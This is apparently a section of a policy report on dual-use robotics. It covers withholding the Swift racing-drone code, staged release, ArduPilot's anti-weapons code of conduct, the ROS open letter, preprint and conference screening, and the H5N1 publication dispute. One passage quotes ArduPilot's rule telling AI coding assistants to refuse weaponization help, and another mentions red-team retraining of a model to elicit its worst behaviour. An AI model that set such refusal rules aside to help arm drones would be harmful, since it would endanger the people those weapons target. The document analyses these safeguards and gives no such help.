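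### What the developers published and what they held back

In a two-sentence statement on code, the developers direct readers to pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but cannot be run, and say they will keep the full source code private "to safeguard against potential misuse". They do not say what misuse they had in mind, and they disclose a great deal in the rest of the article.

| Part of Swift | What the developers published | What a copier would still need |
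|---|---|---|
| Control network | Its size (two layers of 128 nodes), inputs, outputs, reward formulas and training settings | A working training program, or the trained network |
| Gate detector | The network's layers and filter sizes | Labelled pictures of gates, and training |
| Simulator | The equations for motion, drag, motors and battery | Many of the coefficients, estimated from flight logs |
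| Error models | The statistical methods and the amount of flight data | Test flights and a motion-capture system |
| Aircraft | The frame, motors, camera, computer and weight | The parts, and someone to assemble them |
| Low-level control | The name of the firmware, Betaflight, which is open | Suitable settings |

A competent group would need time, equipment and test flights to fill in the right-hand column, but the main ideas are all in the article. The aircraft follows Agilicious, an open design for fast drones.

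The developers also released motion-capture recordings of the races. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) independently calculates Swift's best lap from them. Other authors could release similar recordings, because they let outsiders check a result without receiving the program that produced it. Outsiders still couldn't rerun the training to find out whether the method works as described.

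The article mentions no outside assessment of the misuse risk. The university's rules exempted the study from ethics review because it collected no health data. Ethics review is meant to protect participants, here the three pilots, and would not normally cover how other people might misuse the drone.

The Zurich group had been more open with earlier work. Hanover and colleagues' *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) includes a table of open racing software, with links to seven programs on the group's GitHub account, including controllers and route planners. The group does not explain in the Swift article why it treated Swift differently. One plausible reason is that Swift raced using its own sensors, while several earlier systems needed near-perfect position data from motion-capture cameras, which no attacker would have at a target.

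### How long other groups took

In April 2025, a little over nineteen months after the Swift article, a drone from Delft University of Technology knocked out three human champions in a row at a competition in Abu Dhabi. Conditions were harder than in Zurich because the organisers supplied the drones, set the track and allowed no outside tracking at any stage. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 28 metres a second with a single camera, against about 22 for Swift on a different track with a stereo camera. It dates Swift's races to 2022, so the two performances are more than two years apart.

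The Delft team built a different system from Swift. Its control network sends commands straight to the motors, without an intermediate program like Betaflight. To prepare the network for differences between the simulator and reality, the team randomly varied the simulated drone's properties during training, mostly by 40 or 50 percent, so that it learned to fly many versions of the aircraft. The idea of using one network to both steer and control came from research on landing spacecraft, and ESA (2025) traces the winning AI to a European Space Agency laboratory. Delft had also won the leading autonomous race in 2019. With this background, the team might have gained little from Swift's code.

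Swift's developers needed motion-capture cameras to measure the drone's errors. The Delft team avoided this need by calibrating its camera from onboard recordings, comparing where the gates appeared with where they should have been. For anyone hoping to fly fast outside a laboratory, that published method is probably more useful than Swift's private code.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi took more from Zurich. Bosello and colleagues modelled one of their filters on the one in the Swift article and based their controller on an open program from the Zurich group. They used Betaflight and the same model of camera as Swift. Even with this help and ample funding, the institute evidently still finds champion-level racing hard. Bosello and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that their drone can match professional pilots. In their own comparison the human won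 the head-to-head racing, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds to the drone's 5.60. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that in January 2026 another human, Minchan Kim, beat the institute's drone in a best-of-nine final.

Nobody seems to have released a complete open equivalent of Swift that flies a real drone from its own sensors. The closest is *Isaac Drone Racer*, by the GitHub user kousheekc, which credits the Swift article. It lets anyone train a racing network in minutes, with 4,096 simulated drones flying at once, compared with the 100 that Swift's developers used. But the simulated drone receives its exact position and speed, which a real one never has, and flying from camera and motion-sensor data is still on the developer's list of next steps. The project therefore covers much of Swift's training in simulation but not the perception that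 let Swift fly on a real track.

People with far fewer resources have also tried autonomous drone racing. *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Drone Racing for Nanocopters Using a Self-Developed Motion-Capture-System* describes Maurice Zemp's final-year project at a Swiss secondary school. Inspired by the Zurich group, he set out to make a very small drone race through gates by itself, and developed his approach from scratch. The basic technique is clearly within reach of a determined teenager, although a small drone in a room with its own tracking system is much less advanced than Swift.

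### What racing teams do with their code now

The newer teams also keep much of their code private, though they don't give the reason Swift's team gave. Bahnam and colleagues published their reward formulas and the training settings for six networks, but their article has no statement about code. They do write that such speeds "immediately suggest military applications", both offensive and defensive, and that they hope and expect the main uses to be civilian. Bosello and colleagues count their perception and control software among their main contributions, but the only release they list among them is flight data from a world-champion pilot.

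In *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, military analysts Bunker and Bunker (2026) called Delft's victory an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. AlphaGo is the program that beat a champion at the board game Go.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anduril, an American defence company, uses its autonomous race, the AI Grand Prix, to recruit engineers. The prize pool is $500,000, and a member of the winning team can receive a job offer. Under the race's *Official Rules*, teams keep ownership of their code, and the organisers may use it only to run and judge the competition. Teams must disclose any open-source software they rely on. The rules bar Russian citizens, citing American trade restrictions, but let each team decide whether to publish its code afterwards.

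A team competing for money and jobs has good reason to keep its code private even if it isn't worried about misuse. Nothing suggests that Swift's developers were insincere in citing safety, but a group protecting its lead would publish roughly what they did: the results, the method and some data.

### What withholding can have achieved

For a given person who wants to misuse a program, the delay from withholding it is roughly

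delay = min(*R*, *E*) − *C*,

where *R* is the time needed to rebuild the program from the published description, *E* is the time until somebody else releases an equivalent, and *C* is the time needed to get the original code working.

Suppose a well-equipped laboratory could rebuild Swift in twelve months, or get the original code running in three. Withholding the code would delay the laboratory by nine months, or less if an equivalent appeared sooner. A group with no engineers could never rebuild Swift, but it couldn't do much with the original either, because research code written for one drone and one track rarely works on another without skilled help. The delay would be longest for people who can adapt a working program but couldn't recreate one from equations. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Delft's nineteen months don't measure *R*, because the team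 followed its own method and had started years earlier.

An attacker would have had to adapt Swift considerably. Swift flies a known course and uses the gates as landmarks. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* lists wind, changing light and less clearly defined gates among the conditions it would have to handle elsewhere. The attacker would have had to replace the gate detector and find another way to correct drift in the drone's estimated position. The developers did publish the part of Swift that carries over most easily to other tasks, which is the method of measuring real errors and adding them to the simulator.

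Withholding the program probably spared its developers the experience of ArduPilot's founders, whose software was used to fly drones into an air base. It may also have delayed some moderately skilled users by months. It can't have stopped a state, which could hire people like the Delft team, or kept another group from publishing a better method. The benefit was modest, and other researchers lost a working program to test and build on. On this evidence, the decision was defensible but did little for security, and the case for it has weakened since April 2025.

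### Staged release

The developers' statement includes no date or condition for reconsidering. In a staged release, which falls between full publication and permanent withholding, the decision is provisional. The author releases the work in parts, watches for misuse after each one, and continues or stops depending on what happens.

The best-known precedent comes from AI. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). OpenAI published a small version first, then larger ones, and released the full model that November. Axios treats the episode as the start of the company's retreat from fully open releases, so releasing a model in stages can lead to less openness even when it is intended to lead to more.

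Mira Murati, who was at OpenAI at the time, now runs Thinking Machines, which published its policy *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026. The policy concerns a model's weights, the numbers a user needs to run and alter it. Because nobody can recall weights after release, the company first asks whether the model is safe, including after someone has removed its guardrails, and whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning for example that organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress.

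The policy lists several steps between secrecy and open weights. The company might let people use the model only through its servers, where staff can monitor use, or let them adapt it there without downloading it. It might also give access first to defenders it has vetted. At each step it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky today might become acceptable later as defences improve.

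The company admits that defenders need access to a capable model to prepare for it, but that each extension of access adds people who could misuse it. It also has to move through the stages quickly, or defenders will be studying a model that newer ones have surpassed.

Thinking Machines has so far applied the policy only to easier cases. Its Inkling models are not among the most capable, so the company mainly assessed how much risk they would add beyond that of existing open models. It ran its own tests, had four outside organisations look for problems, and retrained the models to bring out their worst behaviour. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk, and published the weights. A much stronger model would be a harder test of the policy, because the company would have to withhold something its customers wanted.

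Swift's developers could have staged their release in a similar way. They could have published the article and pseudocode first, then shared the simulator, and later the trained network, with laboratories that identified themselves. They could have released everything once another group had published something equivalent. The Delft result would at least have prompted a review.

Some of the AI company's steps don't suit robots, though. A language model can run on its owner's servers, but a racing drone has to make 100 decisions a second on board, so anyone who flies one normally has a copy of its controller. A laboratory could offer a hosted simulator where outsiders test the controller on their own tracks without receiving it. This would help them check results but not build robots.

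Watching for misuse between steps is also harder. An AI company can look at requests to its servers, whereas misuse of a drone program happens in a field or a war zone, and people may discover it only when they examine the wreckage. With no register of misuse, a robotics group could easily take six months without reports as evidence of safety, even though nobody had been looking.

### ArduPilot's code of conduct

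Maintainers of an established open project can't withhold code that is already public, but they control the official version, the forum and their own labour. ArduPilot's developers voted to keep all three away from weapons, and their code of conduct, ArduPilot (2018), took effect on 2 January 2018.

Members of the ArduPilot development team pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". They also pledge to try to understand the purpose of the work when they have reason to think a vehicle may become a weapon. Under their code of conduct, it is unacceptable to intentionally change the program to support weaponization, or to knowingly design, test or use weaponized systems that run it. A separate pledge covers aircraft that carry people, because ArduPilot is not certified for them.

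ArduPilot's code of conduct is adapted from a standard document, the Contributor Covenant, whose rules on harassment and courtesy apply when someone is taking part in the project or representing it. The code's weapons rules apply even when a member is not representing ArduPilot. A developer who works on an armed drone for an employer is therefore in breach, even if everything they contribute to ArduPilot is harmless.

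Maintainers enforce the code of conduct. They can edit or reject contributions and comments, and ban contributors temporarily or permanently. Anyone can report a breach by email, and the team must investigate and keep the reporter's name confidential. The code of conduct doesn't provide for an appeal.

ArduPilot's weapons rules do not bind the public. Its licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run and modify the program for any purpose, and the project would have to change those terms to restrict end use. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service could break all of the weapons rules without breaching the licence, and as far as anyone has reported, it was not a member whom the project could expel.

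### The rule on the forum

In a thread on the ArduPilot forum titled *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user asked how far militaries use the software and whether the developers knew. A member of the development team called such use regrettable and pointed to the vote and the code. He acknowledged that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts, and wrote that the team could do little "other than not supporting them and not advertise them". He also said that the project fully supports search-and-rescue equipment, and that there can be very little difference between this equipment and a weaponized version.

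ArduPilot can release a load over a chosen point, and hobbyists use this to drop bags of flour or fruit. Another participant had "always cringed a bit" at the feature, because working out when to release a bag of flour is the same problem as working out when to release a bomb. He had therefore become selective about whom he helped and how.

The code forbids changes that *intentionally* support weaponization. That rule can be applied to a contributor who announces that they are building a weapon, but it doesn't settle what to do about payload drops, which work equally well for rescue and for attack. Someone who writes a release function for lifebelts doesn't intend to support weaponization. Removing the feature would take it from rescuers, while an armed group could restore it from an old copy.

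Not all the forum's members want the spirit of the rule applied everywhere. One wrote approvingly of a drone running ArduPilot that was helping to defend a civilian population, and said that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty. The code makes no exception for self-defence. Another member asked whether someone could close the thread to stop people posting ways to use ArduPilot as a weapon.

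The thread contains explanation of the policy and private reluctance, but no formal refusal, because nobody in it asked for help with a weapon. Such a rule may mostly work this way, with volunteers not answering questions that make them uneasy and the people who asked having to find the answers on their own.

ArduPilot has since extended the rule to AI coding assistants. In a file in its repository, the project instructs them never to "generate code that supports weaponization" and to refuse to help prepare contributions that would violate the code of conduct. People who submit AI-assisted work must disclose it and take full responsibility for it.

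The instructions are a sensible addition, because a volunteer's refusal matters less if an assistant will answer the same question at once. Someone who copies the repository also copies the prohibition, perhaps without noticing, and it carries over if they open the code with an assistant that reads such files. But a user can delete the file in a second, and the instructions only work if the assistant recognises a weapons request. It may well help someone who asks for a more accurate way to drop a parcel.

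### What ArduPilot's rule changed

The rule did not keep ArduPilot out of the weapons used in Spiderweb, and the developers had never said it would. They had promised only to withhold their own help, and there is no sign that any of them helped with Spiderweb.

Withholding help can matter when the person asking depends on it. A small armed group might need an expert's answer to get an unfamiliar drone to hold its position, and would find it harder to keep a private version of ArduPilot up to date than a state agency with its own engineers would. The code of conduct therefore probably slows the same moderately skilled users as Swift's missing source code does, and for a similar reason, but it has less effect on them because they start with a complete and well-documented program.

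The rule most clearly affects what the official version contains. It gives maintainers an agreed ground for refusing, for example, a target-tracking function offered by a company that makes attack drones. The company then has to maintain that function separately and can't count on volunteers to test it. Nobody has published a count of contributions that maintainers refused for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

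The rule could also limit what the project learns about how people are using its software in the war. A Ukrainian developer who arms drones running ArduPilot breaks the rule, and would have to stop, leave the team or keep quiet. If the developer kept quiet, the project would miss information that a register of misuse would need.

### The 2022 open letter and the military version of ROS

ROS is in much the same position as ArduPilot, since its licences are permissive and armies use it. Its stewards at Open Robotics helped Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics and other manufacturers write the 2022 open letter against weaponizing general-purpose robots, and also signed it. The signatories pledged not to weaponize their mobile general-purpose robots, or the software that makes them work, and not to support others in doing so.

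The pledge could have practical effects for companies that sell robots. A manufacturer can refuse a sale, decline to repair a machine or stop sending updates, although resellers can weaken these controls, as Nvidia's experience with its modules in Russian drones suggests. Open Robotics had less control, acknowledging that its licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of its software in weapons. It promised instead to give no direct help, in expertise or labour, to people building weapons. It said that this had been its policy from the start, so for Open Robotics the letter mainly made an existing practice public.

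A member of the ROS forum accused the signatories of hypocrisy in a post titled *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*. The accusation concerns the US Army's Robotic Technology Kernel, software for military ground vehicles that the post links to ROS. According to material quoted in the post, an army project fitted four of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots with sensors for a light version of the kernel, which was also meant to provide a baseline for robotic combat vehicles. The post adds that the army had used Clearpath's wheeled robots to develop software for such vehicles, and that a related system, which also relies on ROS, leads to an automated gunner.

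The writer also had a personal grievance, because others in the community had criticised him for mounting a toy gel-pellet gun on his own robot dog. He asked why this was more offensive than contributing software to ROS-M, the military branch of ROS. He also asked why a video of a Chinese robot dog with a machine gun alarmed people if they accepted military applications at home.

The post makes a stronger case against the pledge's wording than against the companies' honesty. The quoted passages show that the army used Spot and ROS, but not that Boston Dynamics or Open Robotics staff helped. On that point, the writer only challenges readers to believe that nobody did. The army could have bought the robots and downloaded the software like anyone else. The charge against Clearpath is more serious because the writer says the company actively supported the vehicle programme, though he doesn't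 specify what its staff did.

The pledge can be read narrowly or broadly, depending on what "support" means. If it means attaching a gun, or helping someone to attach one, a company can sell an unarmed robot to an army and keep its promise. If it includes supplying a platform on which the army develops software for an armed vehicle, some signatories may have been in breach when they signed. Companies with military customers could hardly have accepted the broad reading, but the narrow one leaves out much of the work that goes into developing a weapon.

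No signatory replied in the thread. The only substantive response came from a reader who had just learned that ROS-M existed and thought it "isn't cool". Of the accused, Open Robotics came closest to an answer in its announcement of the letter, which distinguishes between use that it can't prevent and help that it won't give. That answers the charge about the army's use of ROS, if nobody at Open Robotics worked on the project. The distinction doesn't help a company that sells robots to an army, because such a company chooses its customers. The company could answer the charge by publishing which military programmes it supplies and what its staff do for them, and the letter could have required every signatory to do so.

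## Screening by preprint servers, journals and conferences

After an author decides to publish, the next people who could stop a dangerous paper are preprint server moderators and conference or journal reviewers. In robotics, they check whether the work is genuine research, sound and suited to the venue. Their instructions contain almost nothing about how others might misuse it.

### What happens to a robotics paper today

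When a robotics group uploads a manuscript to arXiv, it picks a subject category, normally robotics, in the computer science section. Staff check the file for technical problems. Before the paper becomes public, a volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field looks at it and can move it to another category or raise a concern about its quality. If the moderator does nothing, arXiv posts it. According to arXiv's page on its *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator may screen ten papers in about ten minutes on a typical day. Most robotics papers appear within two working days.

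arXiv can refuse a submission for being unoriginal, plagiarised, falsified, badly prepared or of no scholarly interest, and it has rules about offensive images. But none of its published grounds for refusal concerns weapons, security or misuse. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, had already looked for such wording in arXiv's account of its moderation and found none. Righetti and Boulanin's complaint that arXiv has "no screening mechanisms" is therefore wrong if taken literally, but right about the kind of screening they care about.

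arXiv would not need a new power to refuse a dangerous paper. It describes its list of grounds as incomplete and reserves the right to decline anything. It has also shown that it can treat one kind of paper differently, since computer scientists must now get a literature review or position paper through peer review elsewhere before arXiv will list it. It could set the same condition for papers on, say, automatic target recognition. What it lacks is anyone with the job of spotting them, and a minute per paper is too little time to work out what a new control method could do in the wrong hands.

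arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023 for about 208,000 new submissions, or roughly a thousand papers each, and AI-written manuscripts have added to their work since then. CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv now suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist. Rejections have risen, and the number of papers held for closer review has risen faster. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said that tools for catching such papers exist, but that they take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date.

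Smaller servers are under even more pressure. Volunteers at the engineering preprint server engrXiv have been declining roughly half of all submissions because so many are plausible-sounding AI text, according to its *Wrap of 2025* (2025). The same volunteers would have to find time to check for misuse as well.

### What robotics conferences and journals ask

The group then submits the paper to a conference or journal, where reviewers read it closely over several weeks. ICRA received a record 5,088 papers for 2026. In the call for papers, the organizers tell authors to disclose any AI-generated text, figures or code and warn that they may disqualify papers that break the rule, but they don't ask how anyone might misuse the work.

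CoRL, the main conference on robot learning, comes a little closer by requiring every paper to have a section on limitations. Its *Instruction for Authors* for 2026 says this section must cover the method's assumptions and the ways it can fail. An author could mention misuse there, but CoRL asks only about failures, and a robot that works well can still be misused. CoRL's *Instruction for Reviewers* allows the organisers to reject a paper without review for four reasons: its format, its scope, a breach of anonymity, or an author's failure to do a share of the reviewing.

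Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), a smaller and selective conference, does have a rule headed "Causing Harm". Its *Call for Papers* for 2027 applies the rule to human participants, animals and damage to the environment, so it concerns harm done during the research. IEEE, which publishes the proceedings of ICRA and of IROS, the other large robotics conference, has a similar rule for its conferences and journals. Authors who experiment on people or animals must say whether a review board approved the work. Neither rule covers harm from later use of the research, so a paper on a drone that hunts people could satisfy both if the tests injured nobody.

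Another RSS rule encourages openness. Authors who promise in their manuscript to release code or data can lose their place in the programme if they don't do so before uploading the final version. The rule is reasonable, because unkept promises of code are a common complaint. But an author who became worried about misuse after submitting would have to choose between releasing the code and risking the paper's place. An exception for documented safety concerns would fix this, though authors could abuse it with the pretexts that Righetti and Boulanin warn about.

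All three conferences accept papers that are already on arXiv. By the time a programme committee rejected a paper as too dangerous, it would often have been publicly available for months, and arXiv treats papers as part of the permanent record once it has announced them. Screening at conferences therefore can't achieve much unless arXiv also screens papers or authors agree to hold back their preprints.

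RSS has created a better time to ask the question, perhaps unintentionally. For 2027 it first takes a short version of each paper, with the method worked out but the experiments missing or preliminary. Reviewers then say what promising papers should add. Some biology journals similarly review a study's methods before the work begins. Smith and Sandbrink proposed that editors could send a worrying plan to a security expert at that stage, who might suggest a safer way to do or report the experiment. A robotics reviewer could likewise ask at the first stage whether the final paper needs to include a targeting demonstration. Researchers could still change course without much extra work, provided they hadn't already posted the method.

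### Ethics review at machine-learning conferences

Many robot-learning researchers also publish at machine-learning conferences, some of which already have a procedure for ethical screening. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, only urges authors to consult ethics guidelines. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, authors fill in a checklist on whether they have discussed harmful effects on society and, if they are releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, what safeguards they have put in place. If an ordinary reviewer flags a paper, specialist ethics reviewers write separate reports on it and the programme chairs make the decision.

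Few papers have been rejected on these grounds. In 2020, the first year of the procedure, NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions. Thirteen went to ethics reviewers, and the organisers rejected four for ethical reasons and accepted several others on condition that the authors made changes. These figures are old and cover privacy, consent and discrimination as well as misuse, but they suggest that this kind of review mostly changes what authors write and seldom keeps a paper out.

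For robotics, that may be an argument in favour of flagging. It adds no work for the thousands of papers that nobody flags, and the specialists read only a handful. But it depends on ordinary reviewers noticing the risk, and someone who has spent a career making drones fly faster may not see a faster drone as a problem.

### How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen

Righetti and Boulanin offer bioRxiv and medRxiv as examples of what robotics is missing. bioRxiv (2022) describes a two-step process. First, staff with scientific and editorial training check that the submission is complete, is a research article with new data, and contains no photographs of patients, while software checks for plagiarism. Then an Affiliate, a volunteer scientist who runs a laboratory, considers whether the paper is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. If an Affiliate is worried, the staff discuss the paper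 and can consult bioRxiv's founders or outside advisers. They may return it for changes or decline it.

medRxiv works the same way with more checks, because a doctor or patient might act on a medical preprint straight away. The volunteers are clinicians and other health professionals. According to medRxiv (2022), staff also look for ethical approval, for details that could identify a patient, and for the registration number of any clinical trial.

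| Server | Who looks | Does anyone ask about harm? | Usual time | Share turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (robotics) | Staff and a volunteer moderator | No | 1–2 working days | No overall figure |
| bioRxiv | Staff and a volunteer laboratory head | Yes | 24–48 hours | About 5% on all grounds (2022) |
| medRxiv | Staff and a volunteer clinician or health professional | Yes | 2–4 days | No figure |

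The table suggests that asking about harm doesn't have to slow a server down much, which is encouraging for anyone who wants screening in robotics. But it also makes biology's screening look more like a security check than it is. The 5 percent includes papers declined for being the wrong kind of article, and bioRxiv doesn't say how many it declined as dangerous. Its example of a harmful paper is one that disputes the link between tobacco and cancer. The fear there is that the public will believe something false, which is different from the fear that a swarming paper is correct.

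The servers showed the same priority during the pandemic. Richard Sever, who co-founded both, recalls in *The Story behind the Science* (2026) that they declined papers that might undermine public health measures, and that staff used the abbreviation BAPR, "better after peer review", for work they didn't want to post unreviewed. They were afraid that a weak paper would start a run on a common medicine. They eventually declined all papers proposing COVID treatments based only on computer predictions. Critics accused them of recklessness for posting COVID papers at all and of censorship for declining any. One eminent biologist called them "wimps", and a British doctor said they had blood on their hands for not posting his endorsement of hydroxychloroquine.

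The servers have rules about deliberate misuse but apply them flexibly. Smith and Sandbrink report that medRxiv used to decline work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, then began accepting such work on the COVID virus because researchers needed it quickly. They also found several papers on bioRxiv describing ways to engineer viruses, and inferred that its standard was fairly permissive. They could not find a public explanation of what bioRxiv counts as dangerous.

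Robotics could copy the procedure fairly easily by adding one question to the moderator's list and a small group to consult when the answer is yes. The reasoning behind "better after peer review" would apply less well, because peer review can remove the danger of a false claim about a drug by showing that it is false, whereas showing that a method for guiding drones works increases the danger.

### The H5N1 bird-flu papers

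Biology journals have faced a harder problem, which is how to handle papers that are dangerous because their findings are correct. The best-documented case began in 2011 with two experiments on H5N1, a bird-flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams with American government funding wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with a human flu virus, and the result also spread through the air. Flu researchers use ferrets because the disease behaves in them much as it does in people.

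Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce its advice. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September, so the main finding was already known.

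Health officials watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds needed the details that the board wanted to remove, and there was no system for sharing them with only some people. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could set one up quickly. They preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. Leading flu researchers had already agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

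At the end of March 2012 the board looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to do serious harm. They also thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and that secrecy could damage the international cooperation that flu monitoring depends on. Fouchier had by then made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Many people had assumed from the first reports that they had. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication.

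Fouchier still could not send his revised paper to *Science*. The Dutch government said he needed a licence because H5N1 is on the European list of dual-use goods and sending the paper would export controlled technology. He objected that his work was basic research, which the rules exempt, but he applied, and the government granted the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right, so the case did not settle when a manuscript counts as an export.

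In the robotics debate, supporters of screening could cite this case because it led to clearer papers, a pause in the research and, in March 2012, a new American policy for overseeing such work. Opponents could reply that the full details came out anyway. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists similar disputes over the 1918 flu virus, another bird flu and horsepox, and in each the editors and advisers eventually favoured publication. It also reports that only a minority of life-science journals have a written policy on dual use.

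Removing details has worked at least once. Smith and Sandbrink report that in 2014, editors and authors consulted branches of the US government and then cut information from two papers about the genes for a new botulinum toxin. A gene sequence is easy to cut because the rest of the paper makes sense without it. Some robotics papers also have a dangerous part that can be removed, such as the trained network or a table of settings for a particular aircraft. In others the dangerous part is the idea itself, and removing it would leave nothing to report.

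Time is a bigger obstacle. The board's first and second decisions on two papers were just over three months apart. CoRL reviews its entire programme in about the same time, from late May to early September.

### How many false alarms a screen would raise

The H5N1 paper was also easy to spot. A screen for robotics would have to find a few dangerous papers among thousands that look much like them, and a calculation with illustrative figures shows how hard that is. Suppose the field produces 20,000 papers a year, of which 20 are dangerous. Suppose a screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the others, which would be very good performance.

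The screen then flags 18 of the 20 dangerous papers. It also flags 2 percent of the 19,980 harmless ones, which is about 400. Of the 418 papers on the list, 18 belong there, or roughly one in 23. In general, if *d* is the share of papers that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the screen catches and *f* the share of harmless papers that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *sd* / (*sd* + *f*(1 − *d*)).

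Because *d* is only 0.001, false alarms far outnumber correct flags even though *f* is small. For half the flags to be correct, the screen would have to wrongly flag only 0.09 percent of harmless papers, down from 2 percent.

Reviewers would therefore have to read many papers to find a few dangerous ones. If two experts spent three hours each on every flagged paper, they would use about 2,500 hours a year, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. After clearing twenty harmless papers in a row, a tired volunteer might well clear the next one too. A second stage of review helps. If experts kept 90 percent of the dangerous papers and cleared 95 percent of the false alarms, about 16 dangerous papers and 20 harmless ones would remain. A committee could manage that list, but four dangerous papers would have got through and the 20 harmless ones would still face refusal.

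Some authors would get more false alarms than others. The screen would hardly ever flag a paper on robotic vacuum cleaners, for example. If it made its mistakes at random, a laboratory that submitted ten papers a year would get, on average, one false alarm every five years. If all 400 false alarms fell on 2,000 papers about drones, swarms and tracking, a laboratory that submitted ten papers a year in those fields would average two a year. A delay of a few weeks matters to a student who needs the paper to graduate, or to a group racing another to the same result.

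A recent trial in biology gives some idea of how screening works in practice. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. They first searched for words from official lists, such as the names of dangerous microbes and laboratory techniques, which left 2,361 papers, or 4.5 percent. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

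If the remaining papers were similar, the whole exercise would flag about 550 preprints, or 1 percent of the total, a lower rate than in the calculation above. But nobody knows how many of the flags are correct, because Sharma and colleagues didn't have people check many of them. One flagged paper studied how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which Sharma and colleagues describe as a legitimate public health goal.

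The scores were also unstable. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three runs agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.8, the usual standard for reliable conclusions. The two that a security screener would most want to know about, details of weaponisation and routes for making an agent, scored 0.40 and 0.33. The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected papers an average of 1.16 and a freely downloadable model gave them 0.19, so a server could greatly change its number of flags by switching models. The preprint also names some criteria inconsistently. For example, the sixth is about which tissues a virus infects in one place and about evading immunity in another.

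Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1, which was already dated when the preprint appeared. But robotics papers are harder to screen than biology papers, and a better model won't entirely solve that. Biologists could start from official lists of microbes and techniques, which removed more than 95 percent of the papers before the model was used. The equivalent in robotics would be terms like "tracking", "target", "payload" and "swarm", which also appear in papers on warehouses and crop spraying. A model would have to judge from the text how the work could be used, and most authors describe only the use they have in mind.

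The conferences would also need to change their rules to allow automated screening. ICRA forbids anyone to run a manuscript under review through an AI system because it considers this a breach of confidentiality. CoRL lets reviewers use AI services only if these offer strong confidentiality guarantees. arXiv would find automated screening easier to adopt, since it already uses software to pick out suspicious papers. However, its one-year suspensions are for faults that a moderator can prove from the text, such as an invented reference, and a moderator can't prove that way that a paper is dangerous.

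### When a refused author posts the paper anyway

Even when a committee correctly refuses a dangerous paper, the author can post it on a personal website the same day. Smith and Sandbrink mention personal websites, news articles and conference talks as alternatives, and they know of at least one paper that bioRxiv refused over public health concerns but that later appeared on arXiv. A robotics author whom arXiv refused could turn to smaller servers. Unless a law forbids publication, none of this breaks any rule.

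In the illustrative case, if a third of the 18 dangerous papers appeared elsewhere after being refused, the screen would keep 12 of the 20 off the internet. The other six would be harder to find, because a paper on a personal page doesn't appear in arXiv's daily listings, and fewer people will cite it or build on it. That would hinder someone browsing for ideas, but it would make very little difference to an engineer at an arms company who already follows the author's work. Refusal might even help that engineer, because experts' judgement that a paper is too dangerous to publish suggests that it is worth reading.

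A contributor to the discussion of *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a project proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried about the same effect on a larger scale. Detailed public criteria for rejection could give people who mean harm a list of promising topics. If the rejected papers then ended up on one alternative site, that site would hold an unusually high concentration of dangerous work. The contributor thought these risks manageable and supported screening anyway. In robotics the first risk seems small, because the military uses of swarming and target recognition are already well known. Secret criteria would be worse, since authors couldn't tell what to leave out. Publishing the titles of refused papers would be a mistake, even though it might help people check the committee's decisions.

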